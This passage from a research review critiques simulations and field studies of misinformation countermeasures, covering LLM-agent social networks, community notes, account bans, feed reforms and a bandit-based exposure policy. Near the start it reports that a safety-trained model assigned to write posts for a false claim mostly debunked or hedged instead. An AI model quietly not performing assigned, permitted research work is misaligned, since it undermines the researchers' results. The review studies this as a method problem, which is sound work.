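The model writing a campaign's messages can also fail to argue its assigned side. Nasim and Fay used Claude Sonnet 5 to write the messages, then had another model classify what each one argued. On the MMR claim, 97% of the proponent's messages argued that the claim was false, so both campaigns were debunking it. On a claim that 5G networks harm health, the proponent supported the claim in only 7% of its messages and hedged in 55%. On child mortality, 58% of the challenger's messages supported the claim they were meant to oppose.

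Both sides argued as instructed on only one of the three false claims, the one about the dangers of genetically modified food. On that claim, the proponent's gain peaked around round 4 and disappeared in the quiet rounds, while the challenger's effect lasted. This is the study's most direct evidence on correcting misinformation, and it is encouraging, but comes from a single claim. Researchers who use a safety-trained model to write false posts need to check that the posts actually argue for the falsehood.

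### General warnings and specific corrections

The experiments so far test corrections made while someone is still promoting the story. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at what remains of a false belief after its source has gone. They compare the outcome to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

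Each of their populations has six agents. One, the fabricator, promotes an invented claim, for example that Xiaomi released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan in 2022. The other five have no instruction to favour it. In each of ten rounds, every agent searches a simulated web, reads its neighbours' messages, states whether it accepts the claim and updates a private memory. The fabricator publishes an article in every round, and so does any other agent that accepts the claim.

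In one run with GPT-5.5, an agent was uncertain about the wristband in the first round because only one article mentioned it. In the second round, its top three search results were the fabricator's article and two by other agents that had been persuaded, so the three apparent sources all traced back to one. The agent accepted the claim and published its own article.

Yu and colleagues tested 540 such claims. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, accepted 4% of them when asked directly, but 84% of its agents accepted the claim by the end of a run. When the fabricator was removed halfway through, acceptance five rounds later was within 0.8 percentage points of where it had been, at every level of plausibility. Agents could still find the old articles, and search was the most powerful channel. Acceptance reached 85% with search alone, compared with 28% with conversation alone and 7% with memory alone.

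They then tried four countermeasures, all with Qwen3-8B and with the fabricator leaving halfway.

| Countermeasure | In force | Agents accepting the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.4% |
| Reminder to judge independently | From the start | 79.7% |
| "Official source" labels on background pages | From the start | 83.4% |
| One refutation article on the web | From round 6 | 57.1% |
| Correction sent to every agent | From round 6 | 27.8% |

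The experiment supports the conclusion that specific corrections work better than general advice. It doesn't show that correction works better than prevention, because the preventive measures were general, while the corrections named the claim and declared it false or disputed it. A fair comparison would send the same specific correction before the claim had spread. The official labels could hardly have helped, because the background pages they marked never mentioned the invented product or person. The refutation article did well considering that the web could hold 30 articles in favour of the claim by round 6, and that agents saw only the top three results.

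Every agent received a correction saying that the platform had reviewed the claim and found it false, and that agents should not treat it as fact. A language model trained to follow instructions may simply obey, while real users may not trust the platform as readily. All 540 claims were false, so the experiment can't show whether the same notice would have led agents to reject a true claim.

Qwen3-8B also had one of the higher rates of accepting misinformation among the ten models that Yu and colleagues tested. Average acceptance without countermeasures ranged from 35% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for Qwen3-32B, so these effects may be much larger or smaller with another model.

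### Notes on real platforms

On X, volunteers write Community Notes and rate one another's. A note appears only if contributors who have held different views in the past broadly agree that it is helpful, as Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*. X displays only a small proportion of proposed notes, and gathering enough ratings takes time. In *MOSAIC*, by contrast, a single helpful rating is enough for a post to count as fact-checked.

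A visible note reduces the spread of the post. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found this in 40,078 posts for which users had proposed notes between March and June 2023. The study tracked engagement before and after a note appeared and compared it with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other posts chosen to match the engagement before the note appeared.

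*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) covered all notes from July 2021 to April 2023 and found no evidence that introducing them in the United States had reduced retweets or likes of misleading posts across the platform. Notes appeared too late to affect the early stage, when posts spread most.

These findings are compatible. The overall reduction in engagement with misleading posts is roughly

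c × l × e,

where c is the proportion of that engagement that belongs to posts with a visible note, l is the proportion of those posts' engagement still to come when the note appears, and e is the reduction from then on. Suppose that a note halves later engagement, but that it appears when 70% of the engagement has already happened and that noted posts account for 10% of the total. The overall reduction is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5%. A simulation in which notes appear quickly and on many posts can greatly overstate what they achieve, even if its agents react to each note exactly as people do.

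Chuai and colleagues tested whether receiving a note changes what people post next. They compared 29,049 posts that received a visible note with 28,886 similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared, and tracked the authors for four weeks before and after. After a first visible note, authors' posting changed by −0.1% relative to the comparison group, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 2.6%. The number of misleading posts did not change significantly overall either.

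The result was worse than average for the quarter of authors whose earlier posts were the most misleading, as estimated by a GPT model. They posted 10.2% more after a note (interval 3.6% to 17.2%), and there was weaker evidence that they also produced 8.3% more misleading posts.

None of the simulations above could have revealed such a reaction. In *MOSAIC*, the program supplies the news, so a false item has no author to respond. MADD's malicious accounts post no matter what happens, and Yu and colleagues instruct their fabricator never to change its mind.

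Fan and colleagues directly tested whether simulations can forecast the effects of changes in fact-checking policy on Weibo. They collected three years of activity around five changes, one of which introduced payments of 5 to 50 yuan for approved notes in May 2025. They gave language models the text of each policy and the first 10 or 30 days of data, and had them set the parameters of an agent-based model. The agent-based model then forecast the next 20 or 60 days of submissions, active contributors, displayed notes and engagement. Its forecasts matched actual daily activity poorly. The language models did somewhat better at predicting only whether a measure would rise, fall or stay about the same.

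## Blocking influential accounts and announcing that a story is false

A platform can respond to a false story by announcing that it is false or by blocking the accounts most likely to spread it. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared these policies on networks of different shapes, using the yes-or-no agents described earlier. They took five false political stories from FakeNewsNet, a research collection of news items, and gave them to the best-connected agent. Each run lasted seven days, by which time the story had usually stopped spreading.

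| Network | Agents | Average links | Standard deviation of links | Clustering (0 to 1) | Average steps between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 300 | 12.1 | 3.4 | 0.04 | 2.6 |
| Scale-free | 288 | 11.8 | 9.5 | 0.11 | 2.5 |
| High-brokerage | 300 | 11.9 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 3.0 |

In the high-brokerage network, a few agents called brokers link tight clusters that otherwise have little contact. The standard deviations show that only the scale-free network has real hubs.

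With no countermeasure, stories reached half of the agents fastest on the scale-free network and slowest on the high-brokerage one, where they spread quickly through one cluster but were slow to reach the next. All these differences in speed were statistically significant. Because the agents have about 12 links on every network, this comparison is better controlled than the one by Hu and colleagues.

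### Runs that never started

Li and colleagues excluded runs in which the source agent declined to share the story, because they wanted to study how a story spreads once it has started. Their figures therefore apply only to stories that a prominent account has already chosen to share.

Suppose the source shares three of five stories, and in those three runs a policy cuts the proportion of agents who forward the story from 60% to 30%. Averaged over all five runs, the proportion falls from 36% to 18%. The policy halves sharing in both cases, but the absolute fall is 18 percentage points instead of 30.

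The relative fall could change too if the discarded stories differ from the rest. GPT-3.5 agents are probably less likely in general to share the stories that the source declines, and a policy might work better or worse on such stories. Discarding runs would also be a serious mistake when testing a policy that discourages the source from posting, such as a warning before posting, because it would remove the runs in which the policy had worked. Li and colleagues don't have that problem because none of their countermeasures affects the source's first decision.

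### Three countermeasures

- **Asking for comments.** An agent that shares the story also writes what it thinks of it, including whether it believes it. Its neighbours see the comment when they decide whether to share.
- **Announcing that the story is false.** Once the story has reached 10% of agents, every agent that has received it learns that it is false before deciding whether to share it.
- **Blocking.** At the same 10% mark, the platform blocks well-connected agents with high openness or extraversion, the two traits that had most increased sharing. It also blocks those that have not yet seen the story.

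The table shows how each countermeasure changed the final proportion of agents who shared the story, compared with no countermeasure.

| Countermeasure | Random | Scale-free | High-brokerage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for comments | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Announcing that the story is false | Less sharing | No significant change | Less sharing |
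| Blocking | Less sharing | Less sharing | Less sharing |

On all three networks, announcements and blocking both reduced the proportion of agents who received the story. Blocking reduced it significantly more than announcements did on the scale-free network, but the two did not differ significantly on the others.

The 2024 paper nevertheless concludes that both measures are effective "particularly in scale-free networks". Its own tests suggest that announcements worked less well on the scale-free network than on the others. The tests also show that blocking beat announcements on the scale-free network, but not that blocking worked better there than on other networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats the error for both measures.

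The results also don't rule out that announcements help on scale-free networks. Li and colleagues used a rank test, which compares the order of the results in two sets of runs. The lowest p-value it can give is 0.008 with five runs in each set and 0.10 with three, so three runs could never give a significant result. If each story had only one run per condition, the test could easily have missed a real but moderate effect, especially after some runs had been discarded.

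Announcements might still be less effective on a network with hubs, plausibly because they leave each agent to decide whether to share the story. A single hub that shares it anyway can pass it to dozens of others. Blocking a hub takes that decision away from it. Li and colleagues also stress the role of highly connected agents in scale-free networks.

### What the 10% trigger does

With a 10% trigger, the story can reach well over 10% of users before the platform acts, because it can spread so far in a single day. On the random network, the best-connected agent probably has about 22 neighbours, so the first day of sharing leaves the story just short of the 30 agents needed to set off the trigger. If half of those neighbours share it the next day, each with about 11 others, it will have reached well over a third of the network before the platform acts.

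On the scale-free network, the source probably has far more than 30 neighbours, so the platform can act after the first day. On the high-brokerage network, the source's neighbours are mostly connected to one another, so the story reaches fewer new agents on the second day and may still be confined to one or two clusters when the platform acts. Li and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks between clusters explain why both measures tended to work better on this network than on the random network, where they recommend acting earlier. Some of the difference between networks may come from how far the story had spread when the platform acted, and a trigger based on time instead of reach could give a different ranking.

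### What the tests leave out

Blocking accounts lowers the number of agents who share the story even if it has no effect on anyone else. Li and colleagues describe the targets as the top 20% of agents with the relevant traits and the most connections. This rule is ambiguous and could cover about 45 to 60 agents, or 15% to 20% of the network. These agents are the most inclined to share, and none of them can do so after the trigger. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen agents in a comparison run would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing influential ones.

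The rule also differs from what platforms do because it selects accounts for their personality and connections, whether or not they have ever shared anything false. Platforms don't normally have their users' personality scores. All five stories were false, so the experiment can't measure how much true news the blocked agents would have spread. Losing true news was the main drawback of blocking in Gausen and colleagues' model. The announcements are always correct, unlike real ones and the verdicts of the simulated checkers in *MOSAIC*.

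The test of comments doesn't quite match the idea behind it. Li and colleagues expected that having to put an opinion into words would make agents think more critically and share less on impulse. But the agent writes its comment after deciding to share, in response to a prompt that describes it as "about to share" the story, so the comment can influence only the people who receive it. The result is evidence that friends' comments did not discourage agents from sharing, but it doesn't show whether writing a comment before deciding would have made them more cautious.

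An expanded version of the study, from 2026, compares the simulation with real data. The team ran the simulation on a community from the Higgs dataset, a record of Twitter activity around the announcement of the Higgs boson in July 2012. They report that the simulated spread shared key qualitative features with real rumours. This makes the simulation somewhat more plausible, but a qualitative match is easy to achieve, since even the basic epidemic model produces a fast rise followed by a plateau. The comparison also can't check the results for the countermeasures, because the Higgs rumour turned out to be true and nobody was blocking its spreaders or announcing that it was false.

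### When other users fill the gap

Only one story circulates in each of Li and colleagues' runs, so a blocked agent's followers have nothing else to share. On a real platform, they would see other posts instead. In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters, using an extended version of SimSoM, a rule-based simulator without language models. Its simulated users follow one another and, at each step, either write a post or reshare one from their feed. The feed mixes posts from accounts they follow with trending posts, and ranks them by appeal and age.

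Verdolotti and colleagues fitted the simulator to 819,952 posts and reshares about COVID-19 vaccines by 74,234 Italian-language Twitter users, from December 2020 to November 2021. They call content "low-quality" if it links to sites that NewsGuard rates poorly for reliability, so even an accurate article on such a site counts as low-quality.

The fitted simulator came close to the real data in several respects. Posts made up 58% of activity, compared with 55% in the real data, and activity was almost as concentrated among the busiest users. Timing was less accurate, with a median delay of 4.9 hours before a post's first reshare, compared with about six minutes on Twitter. Verdolotti and colleagues argue that this has little effect on results averaged over days.

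They then banned five accounts on day 186 of a 306-day run. Four methods took turns at choosing the five:

- The TASH-Index scores users by how often others reshare their posts, with more weight on recent activity.
- A random forest, a machine-learning method, combines several features of a user's behaviour.
- Repost count ranks users by how often low-quality reshares involve them.
- Coordination centrality looks for users whose pattern of resharing resembles that of many others.

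For each method, the researchers estimated the effect of the ban in two ways. First, as studies of past data usually do, they took a run without a ban and deleted the chosen accounts' activity after day 186. Second, they banned the accounts during the run and let the other users continue with the resulting feeds. They compared the two estimates within each of 30 networks of 50,000 users. The table gives the average fall in the low-quality share of daily content, in percentage points.

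| Method of choosing accounts | Activity deleted afterwards | Accounts banned during the run |
|---|---|---|
| TASH-Index | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Random forest | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Repost count | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Coordination centrality | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For the TASH-Index, the ban during the run had a 21% smaller effect than estimated from the deletion, a gap of 1.6 points (95% interval 0.9 to 2.4). For the random forest, the effect was 12% smaller, with weaker evidence for a gap (p = 0.05). The other two methods mostly missed the important spreaders, so there was little effect to overestimate.

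Verdolotti and colleagues explain the gap by compensation, meaning that the remaining users reshare other low-quality sources. Because the outcome is a share of all content, compensation can produce the gap only if the replacement items are worse, on average, than what remains after the ban. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 daily items are low-quality, and that 100 of those come from the accounts to be banned. Deleting them leaves 150 of 900, or 16.7%. If users then add 100 items of the same average quality as the rest, the share stays at 16.7%. If half of the added items are low-quality, it rises to 20%.

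The simulator's rules make this likely. Users whose own content is very low quality prefer to reshare similar material, so when their favourite source disappears, they look for another. The size of the compensation depends partly on how strong the modellers made that preference.

In the check against real data, removing top-ranked users had a similar effect on the real and simulated records, but both removals were after-the-fact deletions. The Italian data include no actual ban of these five accounts, so they can't show how followers would react to one. Verdolotti and colleagues recommend treating estimates from past data as an upper bound on the effect of a ban. This holds in a simulation where users react only by resharing something else, but if a ban also makes other people more careful, the real effect could be larger than the estimate.

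### Removing accounts from real platforms

On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter carried out a much larger ban, removing about 70,000 accounts, including President Trump's. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) simulated how the removals of early 2021 would have changed the spread of false stories during the November 2020 election. They fitted a model of disease superspreading to 10.5 million tweets from 454 bursts of misinformation, then removed from the simulation 1,504 accounts that had disappeared from Twitter by late January 2021.

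Bak-Coleman and colleagues report 30% fewer posts, but with an 89% interval of 10% to 23%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. They compare this result with a prompt that makes everyone share 10% less, which reduced posts by 26%. A rule that bans verified accounts after three false stories cut posts by about 13%. Speed mattered more than either measure. Deleting every post about a story within 30 minutes prevented 94% of posts, while deleting them after four hours prevented 56%. These figures assume that the platform catches every story.

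*Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024) used a panel of more than 500,000 active users and found that, after the removal, followers of the removed accounts also spread less misinformation. According to UC Riverside's *Jan. 6, 2021 Insurrection at the Capitol* (2024), these followers had shared more links to misinformation sites than the panel average before the removal and shared fewer afterwards. They did not compensate for the missing posts by sharing more, and deleting only the banned accounts' posts from past data would have missed the drop in their sharing. But the ban coincided with the Capitol attack and its aftermath, so the study couldn't determine how much of the fall the ban had caused. Many people who shared misinformation and had not been banned also left Twitter.

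Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, by contrast, found signs that other communities compensated for the removed accounts. They sorted the accounts behind more than 400 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into 25 communities and used each community's earlier activity to forecast what it would have done without Twitter's policies. After the January removal, the odds that a tweet came from the community around Trump's account were 86% below the forecast. From March 2021 to late 2022, the odds were 3.6 times the forecast for a community of right-wing influencers and 2.7 times for one of right-wing commentators. Tweets from these two communities also drew more retweets per follower, and the sites they linked to became less reliable.

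Broniatowski and colleagues describe these as associations and don't claim that the removal caused the increases. A forecast based on 2020 has to predict almost two years in which vaccines arrived and became a partisan issue. A community's share of vaccine tweets can also rise because others lose interest in vaccines. The findings are still compatible with the fall among followers, because the earlier study tracked individuals' links to misinformation of every kind, while this one tracked communities' tweets about vaccines over a much longer period.

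Broniatowski and colleagues also saw more talk of civil liberties and censorship among vaccine sceptics, which they tentatively interpret as a backlash. Neither Li's agents nor SimSoM's users can react this way, because they never learn that the platform has banned anyone.

The effect of a removal can also change direction over time. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, tracked Twitter users surveyed before the ban and compared them with similar Reddit accounts. The news the Twitter users shared became more extreme immediately after the ban, then drifted towards the centre over the following year. The Reddit accounts showed neither change. A simulation that stops after seven days, like Li and colleagues', could capture only the first change. Conservative users were less likely to remain active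 on Twitter, which may account for part of the later drift.

Evidence from other settings is similarly mixed. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues) found that Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content but that overall engagement with such content did not fall. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn, 2026) lists nine earlier studies of removing content or accounts, of which six found a significant effect and three did not. The paper's own study of cancer misinformation on Twitter suggests one reason for the disagreement. Most of the platform's measures were followed by lasting declines in the number and activity of bots, but possibly not of human users. A study that counts bots and humans together can therefore report a success that is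 mostly a decline in bots.

Banned users may also continue posting on other platforms. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) found that people banned from Twitter were five times as active on Gettr, an alternative platform, as people who used both. Some of that difference may have existed before the ban, since very active users have more opportunities to break the rules. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) found that when all of Parler, another such platform, was offline for several weeks in early 2021, overall activity on fringe platforms increased as people turned to others such as Gab and Rumble.

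Prominent people can still lose much of their audience when they move to another platform. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) covers 165 bans of 101 influencers and estimates that, a year later, attention to them had fallen by 63% on Google and 43% on Wikipedia. Attention to a person is only an indirect measure of misinformation, because others can take up the same claims. But it can reveal when an influencer has moved and kept their audience, which a count of posts on the platform that imposed the ban cannot. Li and colleagues' simulation and SimSoM each contain a single platform, so they record a banned user as silent even if, in reality, that user would be posting the same stories elsewhere.

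## Changing the feed, and letting an algorithm learn the policy

A platform can also change which posts its users see without blocking any accounts. Most researchers who simulate this use fixed rules, such as showing the newest posts first. *PolicySim* instead uses an algorithm that adjusts the feed while the simulation runs. The experiments with fixed rules measure contact between political opponents or attention to news, not misinformation, but a platform could use the same methods to show a false post to more or fewer users.

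### Feeds that favour agreement between opponents

Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues compared three feeds in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023). They based 500 agents on respondents to the American National Election Study, a large survey of voters, and ran them on GPT-3.5. Some agents chose a news story from 1 July 2020 and shared it with a comment. Others then read the posts and could like them or reply. Each run covered roughly one day.

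- The "followed" feed showed posts by the 30 accounts that each agent followed, which mostly had similar politics. It ranked them by likes plus comments.
- The "everyone" feed ranked posts in the same way but drew them from all users.
- The "bridging" feed also drew on all users, but ranked each post by its likes from the party opposed to the author's.

Törnberg and colleagues report contact between parties as an E-I index, which is the number of cross-party interactions minus the number of same-party ones, divided by the total. An index of E corresponds to a cross-group ratio of (1 + E)/2, so their index of −0.89 for comments on the followed feed means that 5.5% of those comments crossed party lines. The table gives all their figures as cross-group ratios.

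| Feed | Average toxicity | Cross-party comments | Cross-party likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 0.09 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Everyone | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
| Bridging | 0.07 | 66.5% | 41% |

On the "everyone" feed, agents replied angrily to posts that upset them, and each reply pushed the post higher. The bridging feed had the most contact and the least toxicity. One of its top posts was about LGBTQ representation in country music, a subject that cuts across party lines.

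But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bridging, because the bridging feed also ignores comments, so an angry reply no longer promotes a post. A feed ranked by likes from anyone would show how much of the drop in toxicity comes from ignoring comments.

The 66.5% is also suspiciously high, because random mixing between two parties can't produce more than 50%. One possible reason is that the sample had more Democrats than Republicans, while the feed counted likes from the opposing party without adjusting for party size. Republican posts could then collect more such likes and fill the feeds of the Democratic majority.

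### Six reforms on a network that agents build

The network was fixed in that experiment, but in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) let 500 GPT-4o-mini agents decide whom to follow. At each of 10,000 steps, one agent could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Its timeline had five posts from accounts it followed and five popular posts from other accounts. Larooij and Törnberg ran the baseline and each of six reforms five times.

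In the baseline, the average E-I index for follow links was −0.84, so 8% of links crossed party lines. Attention was very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and 1 if one user gets everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

| Reform | Followers of the most-followed user | Other effects |
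|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show the newest posts first | 56 | Partisan users gained influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | No effect on segregation |
| Favour posts by political opponents | 188 | Little effect on any measure |
| Favour empathetic and reasoned posts | 168 | Less segregation, less influence for partisan users, slightly more inequality |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting |
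| Hide biographies | 192 | Little effect on any measure |

Favouring empathetic and reasoned posts moved the E-I index to −0.74, meaning that the share of cross-party links rose from 8% to 13%. One of the five baseline runs also had an index of −0.74. An average over five runs is less likely to be due to chance than a single result, but the improvement is no larger than the variation between runs of the same set-up.

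Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the basic structure of social media, because they arise even without recommendation algorithms. But half of the baseline timeline consists of popular posts from strangers, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. When they showed the newest posts instead, the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, so the ranking caused much of the inequality. Their conclusion better fits political segregation, which remained under every reform. But Borah and colleagues found that language models can choose like-minded company more often than people do, so the agents may cause some of this segregation.

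They also describe their results as upper bounds on what the reforms could achieve, because they made each reform more extreme than a real platform would. This isn't quite right for the four feed reforms, which changed only the five posts from strangers. A platform that reordered the whole timeline could have a larger effect.

### Adding news or moving it up

In a more recent experiment, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed each of 13,835 agents 40 real Twitter posts at each of 20 steps. They drew the posts from a pool of 467,312, including 32,039 by 35 news outlets rated highly reliable. One group of agents saw an unmodified feed. For the others, the program replaced two or four randomly chosen posts with news posts. In one group with two news posts, it also moved them to first and third place. In another, it displayed them as posts by celebrities such as Taylor Swift or LeBron James.

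The outcome was how often agents liked, reposted or commented on news, or followed a news account. The first column of figures below comes from the average number of news posts in the feed, and the others are estimates from a statistical model.

| Feed | News as a share of the feed | News actions per step | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.3% | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 6.2% | 0.227 | 7.6% |
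| Four news posts added | 11.2% | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added, shown as celebrity posts | 6.2% | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 6.2% | 1.618 | 40.8% |

In the first three rows, agents engaged with news roughly in proportion to how much of it they saw. Adding news gave them more to react to but hardly changed how likely they were to react to any given news item.

Moving the news up had by far the largest effect, but this may reflect how language models process a prompt more than how people use a feed. In the unmodified condition, 70% of all actions fell on the first three posts, and a post in first place got the same engagement whether or not it was news. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, while the model receives all 40 posts in one prompt. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of the effect. A simulation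 that moves false posts down the feed would have the same problem, because those posts might lose engagement mainly because they appear later in the prompt.

Li and colleagues checked their results for added news against a 2024 field experiment on YouTube. In that experiment, the share of news in recommendations rose by 12 percentage points and the share of news in what people watched rose by 16.3 points, a ratio of 1.36. The simulated ratios were 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four. The match is close, but the test is easy to pass because an agent that picked posts at random would have a ratio of 1. Its share of news actions would rise exactly as much as the share of news in its feed.

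### Changed feeds in the field

There is now better evidence on how people respond to such feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 volunteers to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. The volunteers installed a browser extension, which delivered the alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election.

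On average, the five new feeds reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the drop equals roughly two and a half years of growth. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by similar or smaller amounts. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

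The feed most like the bridging feed of Törnberg and colleagues replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. It had no statistically significant effect on hostility by itself, but a feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones did, as did one that added news from reliable sources. The added news did not detectably improve people's knowledge of the news, which is a reason not to treat the engagement that Li and colleagues measured as a sign that users are better informed.

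The trial couldn't measure what happens when everyone's feed changes and people adapt their posts to the new one, because most of each volunteer's friends kept their old feeds. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects in that case. A simulation can change every feed at once, but most of the reforms that Larooij and Törnberg applied to a whole simulated network also had modest effects.

### A policy that learns during the run

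In all these experiments, the researchers chose a rule and measured its effect. Huang and colleagues instead set a goal and used an algorithm called a contextual bandit to search for actions that achieve it. *OLIVIA* (2026) defines the bandit problem as one in which a learner observes a context in each round, picks an action and sees the reward for that action only. The learner therefore has to divide its choices between actions that have worked well and actions it has little data on.

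*PolicySim* has two kinds of action. When the algorithm controls the recommender, an action is a pair of a user and a post, and choosing it means showing that post to that user. When it controls exposure, an action is a pair of a user and a probability. If the probability is 0.3, each of that user's posts has a 30% chance of getting through the platform's filter. A round goes as follows:

1. The program draws up a list of candidate actions. For the recommender, it samples some users and some posts, preferring posts it hasn't recommended before, and forms every possible pair.
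2. It describes each candidate in numbers. It turns the user's profile and recent memories into an embedding, blends this with the average embedding of the accounts linked to the user, and attaches the embedding of the post.
3. One small neural network predicts the reward for each candidate. Another predicts how far that prediction will fall short of the real reward.
4. The program adds the two predictions, ranks the candidates by the sum and carries out the best ones.
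5. The agents react. In the next round, the program calculates the rewards and uses them to train both networks.

Suppose the reward network predicts 0.40 for one post and 0.30 for another, but the other network estimates that the first prediction is 0.10 too high and the second 0.20 too low. The corrected scores are 0.30 and 0.50, so the program explores by showing the second post.

The idea comes from EE-Net. According to *A Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandit Approach to Network Bottleneck Identification* (2022), EE-Net uses a third neural network to make the final choice. *PolicySim* adds the two predictions instead. The blending in step 2 is meant to capture the influence of a user's contacts, but it can add little on this social network, where at least a third of users have no links.

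### The reward for reducing misinformation

For the experiment with the false post about gun registration, the algorithm controls exposure. The reward is

r = mis(u, t − 1) − mis(u, t),

where mis(u, t) is 1 if user u is misinformed in round t and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 if the user stops being misinformed, −1 if the user becomes misinformed, and 0 if nothing changes.

The formula doesn't specify which user u is. If u is the user whose visibility the algorithm has just changed, the reward has little to do with the action. Hiding Anna's posts protects her followers, but the reward would depend on whether Anna herself changes her mind. If u is someone who might have seen her posts, the reward makes sense, but the program then needs a rule, which Huang and colleagues don't give, for dividing the credit when several authors' posts could have reached the same person.

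The reward also does not penalize hiding posts. An algorithm could earn a high reward by hiding everyone's posts, which would stop the false post along with everything else. Huang and colleagues do not report how much visibility users lost under the learned policy, or whether the loss mainly affected those spreading the false post.

### The reward for contact between opponents

In the other experiment, the topic is anti-abortion legislation and the algorithm controls the recommender. The goal is to increase contact between users with opposing stances without making the platform more toxic. The reward for showing a post is the product of three factors:

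- half the distance between the stance scores of the author and the reader, which lies between 0 and 1
- a weight for the type of reaction, such as a like or a retweet
- a factor that should shrink as the reaction becomes more toxic

The paper prints the last factor as max(0, 1 − μ, τ), where τ is the toxicity of the reaction and μ is set to 4. As printed, this is the largest of 0, −3 and τ, which is always τ, so the algorithm's reward would increase with toxicity. The second comma is almost certainly a misprint, and the intended factor is max(0, 1 − μτ).

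If an author has a stance of 0.8 and a reader has a stance of −0.6, half the distance between them is 0.7. If the reaction has a weight of 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Toxicity of the reaction | Reward with 1 − μτ | Reward as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.035 |
| 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.105 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.21 |

Under the intended formula, any reaction with a toxicity of 0.25 or more earns nothing. Toxicity fell in the experiment, which suggests that the program used this formula.

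### What the learned policy achieved

Huang and colleagues compared their algorithm with two simpler bandits. Epsilon-greedy usually picks the action with the best record so far and occasionally picks one at random. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward, with larger bonuses for actions it has tried less often. The first column of figures comes from the experiment on misinformation, and the other columns come from the experiment on contact.

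| Policy | Misinformation ratio | Cross-group ratio | Toxicity | Mean stance | Standard deviation of stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.04 | 0.0556 | 0.014 | 0.47 |
| UCB | 30% | 0.50 | 0.0628 | 0.026 | 0.34 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 26% | 0.14 | 0.0426 | 0.184 | 0.42 |
| Bandit with two networks | 24% | 0.56 | 0.0386 | 0.376 | 0.48 |

If the seeded users all stayed misinformed, all three algorithms greatly reduced new cases, from 20% of users to 4% with the full algorithm, 6% with epsilon-greedy and 10% with UCB. But hiding every post would have prevented all new cases, so the results need a comparison with a cruder policy. Huang and colleagues could, for example, have cut everyone's visibility by the same amount, until users saw as many posts in total as under the learned policy.

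The number of posts that users see can change the outcome by itself. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) measured polarization as the variance of opinions among 100 agents. Recommendations raised it by 0.05 to 0.12 from a baseline of 0.64. When each run was stopped after the same number of exposures as the baseline, the increase was only 0.04 to 0.08.

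The full algorithm outperforms epsilon-greedy by 2 percentage points, or about 18 of the network's 924 users. The misinformation ratios are reported without error ranges. Even if each user's outcome were independent of everyone else's, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. Users in a cascade influence one another, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that the full algorithm contains misinformation better than epsilon-greedy.

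The algorithm also learned from only one false post, while that post was spreading. Huang and colleagues didn't test the trained policy on another false post or in a new run, so it's unclear whether the algorithm learned which users to restrict in general or only who was likely to pass on a slogan about guns and Obama.

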